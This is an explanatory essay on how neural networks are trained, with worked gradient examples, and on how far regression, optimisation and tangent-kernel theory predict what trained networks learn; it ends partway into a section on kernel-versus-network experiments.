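# What deep learning systems learn, and how far descriptions of training explain it

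## How a neural network is trained, and three ways to describe it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Engineers write a procedure, called training, that sets the weights, instead of choosing the values themselves. Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, underlies current chatbots, image generators and predictors of protein structure.

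People who agree on every line of the training code still describe training in different ways. To a statistician, it can look like regression repeated many times, where regression means fitting a function that predicts an output from inputs. An engineer may call it optimisation, a search for weights that score well on some measure. Many researchers would add that training builds representations and algorithms that nobody specified. All three descriptions can be true of the same system, but they differ in what they let people predict about the trained network.

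### What goes into training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system into four ingredients: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. In handwritten digit recognition, the standard classroom example, each data point pairs an image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, with the digit it depicts. The architecture is the form of the function the network computes, before its weights have useful values. The task is expressed as a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the examples. The learning rule, or update rule, starts from weights that are usually random and changes them to reduce the loss.

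Neural networks are built in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the layer's input, which is a list of numbers, usually adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple function called the activation function. A common activation function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The units' results form a new list, which becomes the input to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network's depth is its number of layers.

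Without activation functions, extra layers would not expand the range of functions a network can compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With them, a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any smooth function over a limited range as closely as one likes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Neural Networks* (2022), a set of lecture notes, describes this as going from "basically linear" to "basically anything". This flexibility is useful to engineers, but it makes the result of training hard to predict, because a large enough architecture rules out very little and the result depends almost entirely on which weights training reaches.

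### One training step by hand

The smallest two-layer network has one unit in each layer and no activation function. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by w, and the output unit multiplies the result by v, so the network computes f(x) = v·w·x. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the only training example has input 1 and target 1.25.

The network first computes its output, 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The error (output minus target) is −1, so the loss (half the squared error) is 0.5.

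The next step is to use the chain rule of calculus to calculate each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The gradient for v is the error times the value v multiplies, w·x, which is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The gradient for w is the error times v times x, which is also −0.5. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss.

The update rule then subtracts from each weight its gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, each weight becomes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The output is now 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, slightly closer to 1.25, and the loss falls to about 0.449. Real training repeats this loop many times, and each step normally uses a small random batch of examples.

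In this step, backpropagation produced the two values of −0.5, and gradient descent turned 0.5 into 0.55. Writers confuse the two often enough that *Back Propagation and Other Differentiation*, a section of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, warns against using "backpropagation" to mean the whole learning algorithm. The looser usage still appears in textbooks. For example, *Supervised Machine Learning* says that back-propagation implements stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch version of the update rule.

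Each can exist without the other. Anyone could find the gradient for w by raising w to 0.501, running the network again and seeing the loss drop by about 0.0005. But that takes an extra run for every weight, which is impractical with billions of them. Backpropagation gets every gradient from one backward sweep, because it reuses the error signal at the output for the earlier layers (the same −1 appears in both calculations above). The notes from Carnegie Mellon University also describe networks that need no backpropagation, because their first-layer weights stay at random values and only the last layer learns. So saying that a network "learns by backpropagation" explains how the corrections are calculated, but not what they are for or what they produce.

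### Regression, repeated in two senses

A neural network without a hidden layer can be exactly equivalent to a standard statistical model. With no activation function and a squared-error loss, it is linear regression. Adding the S-shaped logistic function at the end, with the matching loss, makes it logistic regression, the standard tool for predicting a yes or a no.

Shakir Mohamed's essay *A Statistical View of Deep Learning (I)* (2015) extends the connection to deep networks by building them from generalised linear models. These are regressions that pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a function to get the expected output. In a neural network, that function is called the activation function. Repeatedly feeding the output of one such model into the next produces a deep feedforward network. Training it by minimising the usual losses is maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing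 the parameters that make the observed data most probable. A squared loss corresponds to assuming normally distributed noise.

Describing a deep network as regression repeated in depth gives the correct form of the function, but it can mislead about how the function is fitted. A statistician fitting a regression has a target for its output, but in a deep network only the last layer has one. In v·w·x, the data don't give a correct value for the hidden unit, so the correction to w comes from the error in the final output, multiplied by v. Training therefore fits the layers jointly, rather than fitting each as a separate regression to its own data, and what a hidden layer ends up computing depends on what the layers around it compute.

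"Repeated" can also refer to time, because training makes one small correction after another to the same weights. The worked example shows what is special about this process.

| | w and v | Output | Loss | Gradient for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| After one step | 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.449 | −0.521 |
| After two steps | 0.602 | 0.3625 | 0.394 | −0.534 |

The error shrinks while the corrections grow. In ordinary linear regression this cannot happen on a single example, because the gradient is always proportional to the remaining error. A model with one weight u, starting from the same output of 0.25, would have gradients of −1, then −0.9, then −0.81. In the two-layer network, the gradient for w also depends on v, which also changes during training.

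For a tiny change in the weights, the network behaves like a linear regression whose inputs are v·x and w·x. Those inputs were 0.5 at the start and 0.55 one step later. If they had stayed the same, all of training would have been a single regression. Tangent kernel theory makes this precise for networks in which these inputs barely change. When they do change, each step belongs to a slightly different regression problem from the last, because training has changed the inputs.

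*Generalized linear neural network models* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, recalls an attempt begun in 2010 to build a system that would add interactions and non-linearities to regression models automatically. The attempt turned into a "combinatorial nightmare". Fifteen years later, according to the post, modellers just let a large network handle these terms. This shows the appeal of describing a network as a regression model, but the description leaves out how the network handles them, which is what we would like to know.

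### Optimisation, and what gets built

The optimisation description is more general but less specific about the form of the function the network learns. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so the possible settings can be pictured as a landscape in which height is loss and training moves downhill. This holds whether the loss is based on squared errors, probabilities or something unrelated to regression. The description directly supports only the prediction that the loss should fall.

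We can learn little about a network from its loss when many settings of the weights achieve the same loss. In the example above, any pair of weights whose product is 1.25 fits perfectly. Rhee, in *The Learning Mechanics Introduction to Neural Networks*, works through the same problem for linear regression with more weights than examples, where infinitely many solutions fit the data. Gradient descent that starts from zero arrives at the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum, although the loss has no term that favors small weights. Predicting this result requires knowing the update rule and the starting point as well as the loss.

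The last description is of what forms inside the network. When an input passes through, each layer produces a list of activities, which is that layer's representation of the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for policymakers, gives the usual account for images, in which early layers detect edges and simple shapes and deeper ones combine these into faces or objects. The edge detectors form during training, without a programmer writing them, because they help to lower the loss.

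Rhee calls this picture a widely held answer, even "folklore", to the question of why networks with room to memorise their training data still generalise, that is, perform correctly on inputs they did not train on. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University call the picture "basically right" but criticise the habit of giving each hidden unit a meaning. The usual method is to collect the images that activate a unit most and look for what they have in common. The notes describe a 2013 experiment in which Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random mixtures of units in image classifiers and got images that were just as coherent and as easy to interpret. So a layer as a whole may well represent something even if its individual units represent nothing in particular, and a plausible interpretation of a unit is weak evidence that the unit has that meaning.

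A representation is information that the network has available. An algorithm is a sequence of operations that uses this information to produce the output, so showing that a network has learned one takes more than finding the information.

### How language models are trained

Language models go through the same loop in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, uses huge collections of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so the loss is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the objective as maximizing the sum of these log-probabilities over a whole sequence. No human labels are needed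 because the targets are the next tokens in the text. Statisticians would call this multinomial regression, the prediction of one category out of many, with a very deep network in place of the weighted sum.

The second stage, post-training, turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It usually draws on demonstrations, preferences and rewards.

Demonstrations are instructions paired with good responses, and the network trains on them with the same next-token loss, applied to the response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure for training on preferences. The language model generates several responses, people rank them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. On mathematics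 and code, developers can replace human judgement with a reward for answers that pass an automatic check.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 language models, so outsiders can compare how much training each stage involved. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion weights, pretraining and its follow-up phases took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Commercial models use more data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports over 10 trillion tokens of text, including prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

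The stages are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training. The order of post-training also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) documents that Olmo 2 was trained on demonstrations, then preferences, then checkable rewards, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, had reinforcement learning before preferences, and one line of Olmo 3 skipped demonstrations. Post-training takes fewer days than base training, but recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

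The description "repeated regression" still fits one simple method of training with rewards. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a procedure called the Self-Taught Reasoner, in which the model generates answers, a filter discards those with no reward, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Each round is a regression, but on data that the model produced and the filter selected. Predicting the outcome requires knowing what the model could already do and which answers the filter keeps, and calling the process "regression" specifies neither. The optimisation description readily covers training with rewards, but it is vaguer to begin with.

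### Describing the training and describing the product

The word "mechanistic" can be confusing here because researchers apply it to both the training process and the trained network. A mechanistic description of training explains how the weights change, given the data, loss, architecture and update rule. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features and computations inside the trained network. A feature is a property of the input that the network's activity encodes.

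Simon and colleagues point out that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." Researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step. Training is still difficult to analyse because the update to any weight depends on many others, and real data are hard to characterise simply. Even complete access to the training procedure does not explain what the network has learned. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training, but they concede that it will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. They compare such a theory to physics and interpretability to biology. They also observe that interpretability is still largely qualitative, and that its practitioners share no formal definition of a mechanistic description.

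In the two-weight network, the gap between the account of training and the account of the product is small enough to follow. The first is the update rule, and the second is that the network multiplies its input by 1.25. If both weights start at 0.5, training ends with both near 1.12. If they start at w = 0.1 and v = 2.5, which give the same initial output of 0.25, they end near 0.49 and 2.53. Someone who knew only that training lowers the loss could predict the multiplication by 1.25 in both cases, but not that the hidden unit's activity for an input of 1 would be more than twice as large in the first case. Someone who also knew the starting weights and the update rule could predict both.

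The same test applies to large networks, whether or not one accepts the philosophical claim that fitting data differs from learning a skill. The test is how much a person could have predicted about the trained network from a description of its training, before examining the network itself. This includes the network's answers on inputs unlike its training data, the information in its hidden layers, and how its output changes when someone alters the activity in those layers. Carrying out the whole procedure step by step would reveal all of this, but that is just training the network, so a description explains a result to the extent that it lets someone predict it sooner than training would.

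## What has been proved about training as regression

Mathematicians have proved several versions of the claim that training is regression. Some hold for every network but predict very little about any particular one. Others predict a trained network's outputs exactly, but only if its hidden layers barely change during training.

### Regressions stacked in depth

The version in *A Statistical View of Deep Learning (I)*, which builds networks from generalised linear models, is the easiest to prove. Statisticians describe such a model by its link function, which converts the average output into the weighted sum of the inputs. An activation function converts the weighted sum into the average output, so it is an inverse link. A table in the essay matches the terms used in the two fields. The softmax, which turns a list of weighted sums into probabilities that add up to one, corresponds to multinomial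 regression. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero, has a counterpart in Tobit models, which economists use for quantities that can't fall below zero, such as spending.

If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are three such models, a three-layer network predicts

average y = h₃(h₂(h₁(x)))

and that is the whole proof. It assumes a feedforward network, in which information flows only from input to output, and a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. The essay adds that this is a form of basis function regression. The last layer fits an ordinary regression to some functions of the input, and the earlier layers supply those functions. A statistician would normally pick them before fitting (squares, logarithms, products of two variables), whereas training a network picks them along with the coefficients.

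A later essay in the same series, *A Statistical View of Deep Learning (VI)*, treats the output of each hidden layer as the mean of a random variable. The network then becomes a hierarchical model, a standard object in Bayesian statistics, and a penalty on large weights is equivalent to a prior belief about the weights. The match is inexact because an ordinary network passes on the means and drops the randomness. Suppose a hidden unit h is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the next layer computes max(0, h − 0.5). The average output of the random model is 0.25, but a network that passes on the mean of h outputs 0.

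The result about depth is true and useful for translating between fields, but it has little to do with learning. Many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, as in the two-weight network f(x) = v·w·x, and the result can't be used to determine which one training reaches. Determining that requires tracking how the weights change during training.

### The tangent kernel

Take a network with starting weights θ₀ and move the weights slightly, to θ. To a first approximation, the output for an input x changes in proportion to each weight's movement:

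f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the list of rates at which the output (rather than the loss) changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The right-hand side is a linear regression in θ whose input is ∇f(x; θ₀). For the two-weight network, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) are the inputs w·x and v·x from the worked example.

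Training on an example x′ also shifts the output for other inputs. How far it shifts the output for x depends on the tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

which is large when the same weights matter to both inputs. For the two-weight network it is (w² + v²)·x·x′, so a correction that raises the output at input 1 by some small amount raises the output at input 2 by twice as much.

With a squared-error loss and very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at the rate −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ), summed over the training examples. Taking the dot product with ∇f(x) gives the movement of the output:

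rate of change of f(x) = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Nothing in this equation is approximate if K always refers to the current weights. It also isn't much help yet, because K changes as the weights do. But if K happened to stay constant, the equation would be linear and anyone could solve it with pen and paper. The training errors would shrink exponentially, and the network would end at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ·K(x, xᵢ)

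where f₀ is the starting network and the coefficients aᵢ are the ones that make the formula fit every training example. This is kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. It needs only the starting weights and the data, so one could work out the trained network's answers without training it.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays constant during training when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. Their proof covers fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, with a smooth activation function whose second derivative is bounded. The weights start as independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of units in the previous layer. As the hidden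 layers become infinitely wide (the proof widens them one after another), the starting kernel converges to a non-random limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the starting weights. The kernel then stays at that limit for any fixed stretch of training, provided that the total size of the corrections remains bounded, as it does for least squares.

The trained network is still random because its starting function is random. Its average over random starts equals kernel regression, and each network's deviation from that average is zero at the training inputs.

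The theorem also predicts the order of learning. The kernel and the training inputs determine a set of patterns, called kernel principal components, and the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), with its own rate λ. Jacot and colleagues estimated the largest rates for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network with layers of 10,000 units. The largest was 0.0457 and the next 0.00108. The error along the first pattern, which is close to a constant shift of all the outputs, should therefore halve by about time 15, and the error along the second by about time 640. Jacot and colleagues offer this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, since the slow patterns are typically the noisy ones.

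The theorem doesn't specify how wide a network must be, so Jacot and colleagues tried several widths. In a network with four layers, 200 training steps visibly enlarged the kernel at a width of 500 and left it nearly fixed at 10,000. Narrower networks also learned faster than the theory predicts. They attribute this to the kernel's growth, because multiplying the kernel by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it. They used ReLU, which isn't smooth enough for the theorem, but the results still approached the predicted limit. This supports their view that the smoothness assumption only simplifies the proof.

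### Domingos's theorem

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, dropped the assumption of infinite width altogether. A kernel machine is any model that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, so kernel regression produces one. The theorem covers any differentiable model and any differentiable loss, in the limit of infinitely small steps:

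f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ·K(x, xᵢ)

In this formula, K is the path kernel, the tangent kernel added up over training, and b is the starting network's output for x. Each coefficient aᵢ is the negative of the loss derivative at training example i, averaged over training with more weight on moments when the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ was large.

The proof takes a few lines. It starts from the exact equation for the movement of f(x), replaces the error with a general loss derivative, and integrates over the whole of training. This gives one integral per training example, of the loss derivative times the tangent kernel. Multiplying and dividing each integral by the path kernel then gives the formula.

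Domingos drew large conclusions from the theorem. He describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data", and a deep network's weights as a superposition of its training examples. He thinks the theorem gives reason to doubt that deep learning discovers new representations, because the network's features are the gradients of a predefined function. He also thinks it explains why networks fail on inputs far from anything in the training set.

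The main problem is that the coefficients in Domingos's formula depend on the new input x, as he acknowledges in a remark after the theorem. In a kernel machine, the coefficient aᵢ of a training example is the same for every x. Suppose the network's error on some training example is −1 during the first half of training and −0.2 during the second. A new input that resembles the example only in the first half gets a coefficient of 1 for it, and one that resembles it only in the second half gets 0.2. If coefficients may vary with x, any function can be written in this form by setting K(x, x₁) to 1 and letting a₁(x) be the function. Domingos's coefficients are not arbitrary, so the theorem has content, but that content is in the integral, and calling the result a kernel machine adds nothing.

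Domingos also gives a version in which every coefficient is −1 and the loss derivative moves inside the kernel. The coefficients then no longer depend on x, but the new function is not a valid kernel. A kernel must be symmetric, meaning that swapping its two inputs doesn't change its value, and this function uses the correct answer for only one of its inputs.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call the varying coefficients difficult to interpret and prefer to leave the result as an integral. It seems right to say, as they do, that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment, and that the trained network is the accumulated result of a long series of different ones.

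Another problem with the path kernel is that computing it requires the weights at every moment of training. Domingos's kernel is therefore available only after training, whereas Jacot's is available beforehand. By then, running the trained network takes much less computation than evaluating the formula. Domingos's theorem can help explain a prediction by attributing it to training examples, but it can't forecast one.

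### Exact versions

Real training takes finite steps, and Domingos left open how far his result holds for them. Courtois and colleagues proved a version for finite steps with an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed the error term in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a straight line, in a direction set by the gradients at the start of the step. Bell and colleagues therefore hold the training example's gradient at its starting value and average the new input's gradient along the line.

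The first step of the worked example shows the difference. The weights v and w each went from 0.5 to 0.55, with an error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The tangent kernel at the start was 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which predicts a rise in output of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The exact kernel multiplies each weight's average gradient along the step, 0.525, by its starting gradient, 0.5. This gives 0.525 × 0.5 + 0.525 × 0.5 = 0.525 and a predicted rise of 0.0525. The output rose by 0.0525, from 0.25 to 0.3025.

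Bell and colleagues also insist on the strict definition of a kernel machine, in which the coefficients don't depend on the new input. Under that definition, their theorem gives a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss derivative stays constant throughout training, which it doesn't with squared error.

Bell and colleagues do get a single kernel for classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. They count the logarithm as part of the model, so the output is a log-probability and the loss derivative is always −1. But this only moves the shrinking error into the kernel, which now includes the gradient of the log-probability. That gradient approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The theorem also requires all inputs to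 start with the same output, which they arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero, and the kernel has to treat a training input differently from an identical new one. The theorem applies to finite networks, and they computed the kernel for small image classifiers, but computing it still requires the full record of training.

In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extended the formula to the methods engineers use, which train on random batches. These include Adam, a popular update rule that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They replace the sequence of updates with a continuous random process and prove that the expected output is a path-kernel sum over training examples, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. Momentum, which carries part of each update into later ones, adds a weighting over time,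 and Adam's adjustments reweight the directions in which the kernel compares gradients. The formula describes an average over random batches, so an individual network can differ from it. The proof also excludes ReLU, which isn't smooth.

### Does the formula rule out new representations?

Guo and colleagues repeat Domingos's suggestion that gradient descent only selects features from a space that the architecture fixes in advance. That is true of gradients, but equally true of hidden activity. The architecture fixes which functions each hidden unit could compute, and training determines which ones it does compute. People who say that networks discover representations are referring to what training determines, so the theorem gives no reason to give up that claim.

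The inference about failing far from the training data is weak for a similar reason. An experiment by Courtois and colleagues illustrates this, although they read their results as mostly supporting Domingos. They trained a network to fill in a shape from its outline. It was almost perfectly accurate on shapes like those in its training set but failed on a more complicated one. They then reduced the task to a single row of 128 pixels, in which the network must mark each position where the number of outline pixels so far is odd. They designed an architecture that can follow this rule exactly, even at a width of 2.

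At widths below 8, training never found the rule unless the weights started very close to a solution that the researchers had worked out by hand. At widths of 8 and above, it always found the rule, and a network trained on rows with ten outline pixels then handled rows with twenty with an error of about 10⁻⁷. When the researchers enlarged one of the network's filters, training no longer found the rule at any width. Domingos's formula applies to all of these networks if it applies to any, so it can't explain why some of them failed to extrapolate.

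### Lazy and rich training

Kernel regression in the useful sense, with a kernel we can write down beforehand, therefore requires the tangent kernel to stay constant during training. In the two-weight network, the kernel at input 1 is w² + v², so it stays constant when that sum does.

| Start | Output | Kernel | Hidden activity at input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = v = 10 | 100 → 101 | 200 → 202 | 10 → 10.05 |
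| w = v = 0.5 | 0.25 → 1.25 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 1.12 |

In both rows, training raises the output by 1. When the weights start large, the kernel changes by 1%, and regression with a fixed kernel describes training very well. When they start small, the kernel grows fivefold and the hidden unit's activity more than doubles. Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that essentially any model with adjustable parameters, not just a neural network, becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. With both weights starting at 0.5 again, the model 100·(v·w − 0.25)·x has an initial output of exactly 0. To raise the output at input 1 from 0 to 1, training only has to move v·w from 0.25 to 0.26, which changes the kernel by 4%. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 100, the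 kernel would again grow fivefold.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment of this kind in a larger network. A network with 200 hidden ReLU units learned to imitate one with three, on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

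The same choice arises at infinite width, so the result of Jacot and colleagues doesn't hold for all very wide networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units, whose output is the sum of their contributions multiplied by a constant.

If the constant is 1/√n, the starting output is roughly 1 in size, because n random contributions of mixed sign add up to roughly √n before scaling. The gradient for each weight is about 1/√n. To change the output by 1, each weight needs to move by about 1/√n, since n movements of that size, each multiplied by a gradient of 1/√n, add up to 1. With 10,000 hidden units, each weight moves by about 0.01, and as n goes to infinity, the change in each unit goes to zero. This is called the lazy limit, and Jacot and colleagues proved their theorem in this limit.

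If the constant is 1/n, the starting output shrinks to zero as the network widens, and the gradient for each weight is about 1/n. Each weight then has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1, however wide the network is. The learning rate must grow with the width for the weights to move this far in reasonable time. The hidden units change substantially even at infinite width, so this limit is rich. According to Simon and colleagues, later work extended this scaling to networks of any depth.

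Simon and colleagues think the lazy limit is the wrong one for explaining deep learning, because everyone agrees that learning features requires hidden activity to change. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) comes close to the linear regime. So the regression theorem may describe some stages of a model's training better than others.

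### What a second layer changes

Rich training is harder to analyse, but researchers can solve one case exactly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers and no activation functions. These networks can compute only what linear regression can, so any difference in how they learn must come from having more than one layer of weights.

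The analysis assumes a squared-error loss, very small steps, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and targets then split into separate patterns, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output with a certain strength. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the network with one hidden layer behaves like independent two-weight networks, one per pattern. The target y of each two-weight network is the strength of its pattern.

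In each of them, v changes at the rate w·(y − v·w) and w at the rate v·(y − v·w). It follows that v² − w² never changes, which is why the two starting points in the previous section led to different final weights. If v and w start equal, their product s = w² obeys

ds/dt = 2s·(y − s)

The factor 2s is the tangent kernel, and it grows as the network learns. Solving the equation shows that the network has learned half of the target at time ln(y/s₀ − 1)/(2y), where s₀ is the starting value of s. Linear regression with a single layer obeys ds/dt = y − s and, starting from zero, reaches half of any target at time ln 2, or about 0.69.

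The table compares targets of strength 2 and 1, with s starting at 0.001 in the two-layer network.

| Time | Two layers, strength 2 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.8% learned | 0.4% | 50% |
| 1.90 | 50% | 4.3% | 85% |
| 3.45 | 99.8% | 50% | 97% |

The single layer learns both patterns at once. The two-layer network seems to do nothing for a while, then learns the strong pattern quickly, and has almost finished learning it before getting halfway through the weak one. Kernel regression can also learn some patterns before others, as in the digit example, but its rates depend only on the kernel and the inputs. In the two-layer network, the rate also depends on how strongly the inputs predict the targets, so the order in which it learns patterns depends on the task.

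With enough hidden units and enough training time, both models learn the same function. They differ if training stops early. They also differ if the hidden layer is too narrow to represent every pattern, because the network then learns only the strongest ones.

Saxe and colleagues tested whether the formula depends on the special starting weights, and found that the learning curves in simulations with small random starting weights stayed close to it. A network with S-shaped activation functions also learned the same task in much the same way, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues list many later results in which networks learn some components of a task before others, and report that smaller starting weights and greater depth both strengthen this tendency.

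### Learning from fewer examples

A moving kernel can also reduce the amount of data a network needs, which can be proved with a variant of the two-weight network. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 random entries, each +1 or −1, and the target is one of those entries, but the learner doesn't know which.

Kernel regression on n examples, starting from zero, can only produce combinations of n functions, each measuring similarity to one training input. If the kernel is chosen in advance, these functions don't depend on the target. The 1,000 possible targets are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so n functions can account for at most n units of the total variance. With any such kernel, regression on 100 examples therefore explains at most 10% of the variance, averaged over the possible targets, and explaining 90% takes at least 900 examples.

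Now take a network with a separate pair of weights for each entry, f(x) = Σ vⱼ·wⱼ·xⱼ. Let the two weights in each pair start equal, with a product sⱼ of 10⁻⁸. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

dsⱼ/dt = 2sⱼ·gⱼ

where gⱼ is the average, over the training examples, of entry j times the remaining error (target minus output). If the target is the first entry, g₁ starts at 1. For any other entry, gⱼ starts at that entry's correlation with the first one in the training sample, which is usually small.

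Because growth is multiplicative, these differences compound. By the time s₁ has grown by a factor of 10⁸, to about 1, an entry with a correlation of 0.5 has grown by a factor of only 10⁴, to about 10⁻⁴. With 100 examples, the probability that any of the 999 wrong entries has a correlation above 0.5 is less than 0.4%, by a standard bound on averages of random signs. The network therefore almost always finds the right entry from 100 examples, and starting with smaller weights can make the remaining error arbitrarily small. The number of examples the network needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, while the number kernel regression needs grows in proportion to the length.

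This happens because the tangent kernel, 2·Σ sⱼ·xⱼ·x′ⱼ, changes during training. At the start it weights all 1,000 entries equally, and by the end it compares inputs almost entirely by their first entry. If the same network starts with large weights and an output shifted to zero, the kernel barely changes and the 10% limit applies to the network too.

Ordinary linear regression, trained from zero on the same 100 examples, reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads weight over many entries. The two-layer version, trained from small weights, reaches a fit that relies on a single entry. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The two-layer version's bias helps here because the target depends on a single entry. If the target were a weighted sum of all 1,000 entries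 with arbitrary coefficients, no method could reliably find those 1,000 coefficients from 100 examples.

Simon and colleagues cite proofs of the same kind for networks with activation functions. In these proofs, the inputs are normally distributed and the target depends on only a few of many directions. Networks that learn the relevant directions provably need fewer examples than kernel methods.

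## Experiments that compare networks with their regression counterparts

The proofs do not establish how much real networks gain from a tangent kernel that changes during training. To find out, researchers train a network and fit a kernel regression to the same data. The kernel comes from an infinitely wide version of the network, or from the network itself at some point in training, and stays fixed during the fit. If the network is more accurate than the regression, the fixed kernel does not fully account for the network's accuracy.

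### Infinitely wide networks on small photographs

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found an efficient way to compute the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, are the usual architecture for images. They tested the kernel on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

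The networks had 1,024 filters per layer. Networks and kernels had the same depth, filter size, squared-error loss and training images. To keep the comparison fair, Arora and colleagues left out common aids to network training, such as altered copies of the images and batch normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network. Each network accuracy in the table is the best from three learning rates, which gives the networks a small advantage. "Pooling" means averaging each filter's output over the whole image before the last layer.

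| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

Guessing would score 10%, so regression with fixed features does much better than chance. The best kernel beat the previous record for fixed kernels by about 10 points, but networks with pooling and at least four layers were 5 to 7 points ahead of the kernels. Without pooling, going from 3 layers to 21 raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but didn't improve the kernel's, so the fixed kernel doesn't capture what the network gained from depth in that case.

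The kernels outperformed the networks at three layers, but the three-layer network without pooling never fit its training data, so that comparison partly reflects failed training.

The gap between networks and their regression counterparts can vanish on easy tasks. Calder (2021), in *Gradient Kernel Regression*, trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 1,000 images. Regression on the tangent kernel of the untrained network was already 99% accurate, and the trained network only matched it. Calder suggests that the kernel's power comes from the architecture alone. That may be right for this task, but the task is so easy that both methods nearly solve it, so the experiment can't show what either method lacks.

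### How fast error falls with more data

A performance gap between a network and its regression counterpart at one dataset size is weak evidence for either, because more data or different settings can reverse it. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how quickly the error falls as the data grow. In many tasks it falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and a larger β means faster improvement.

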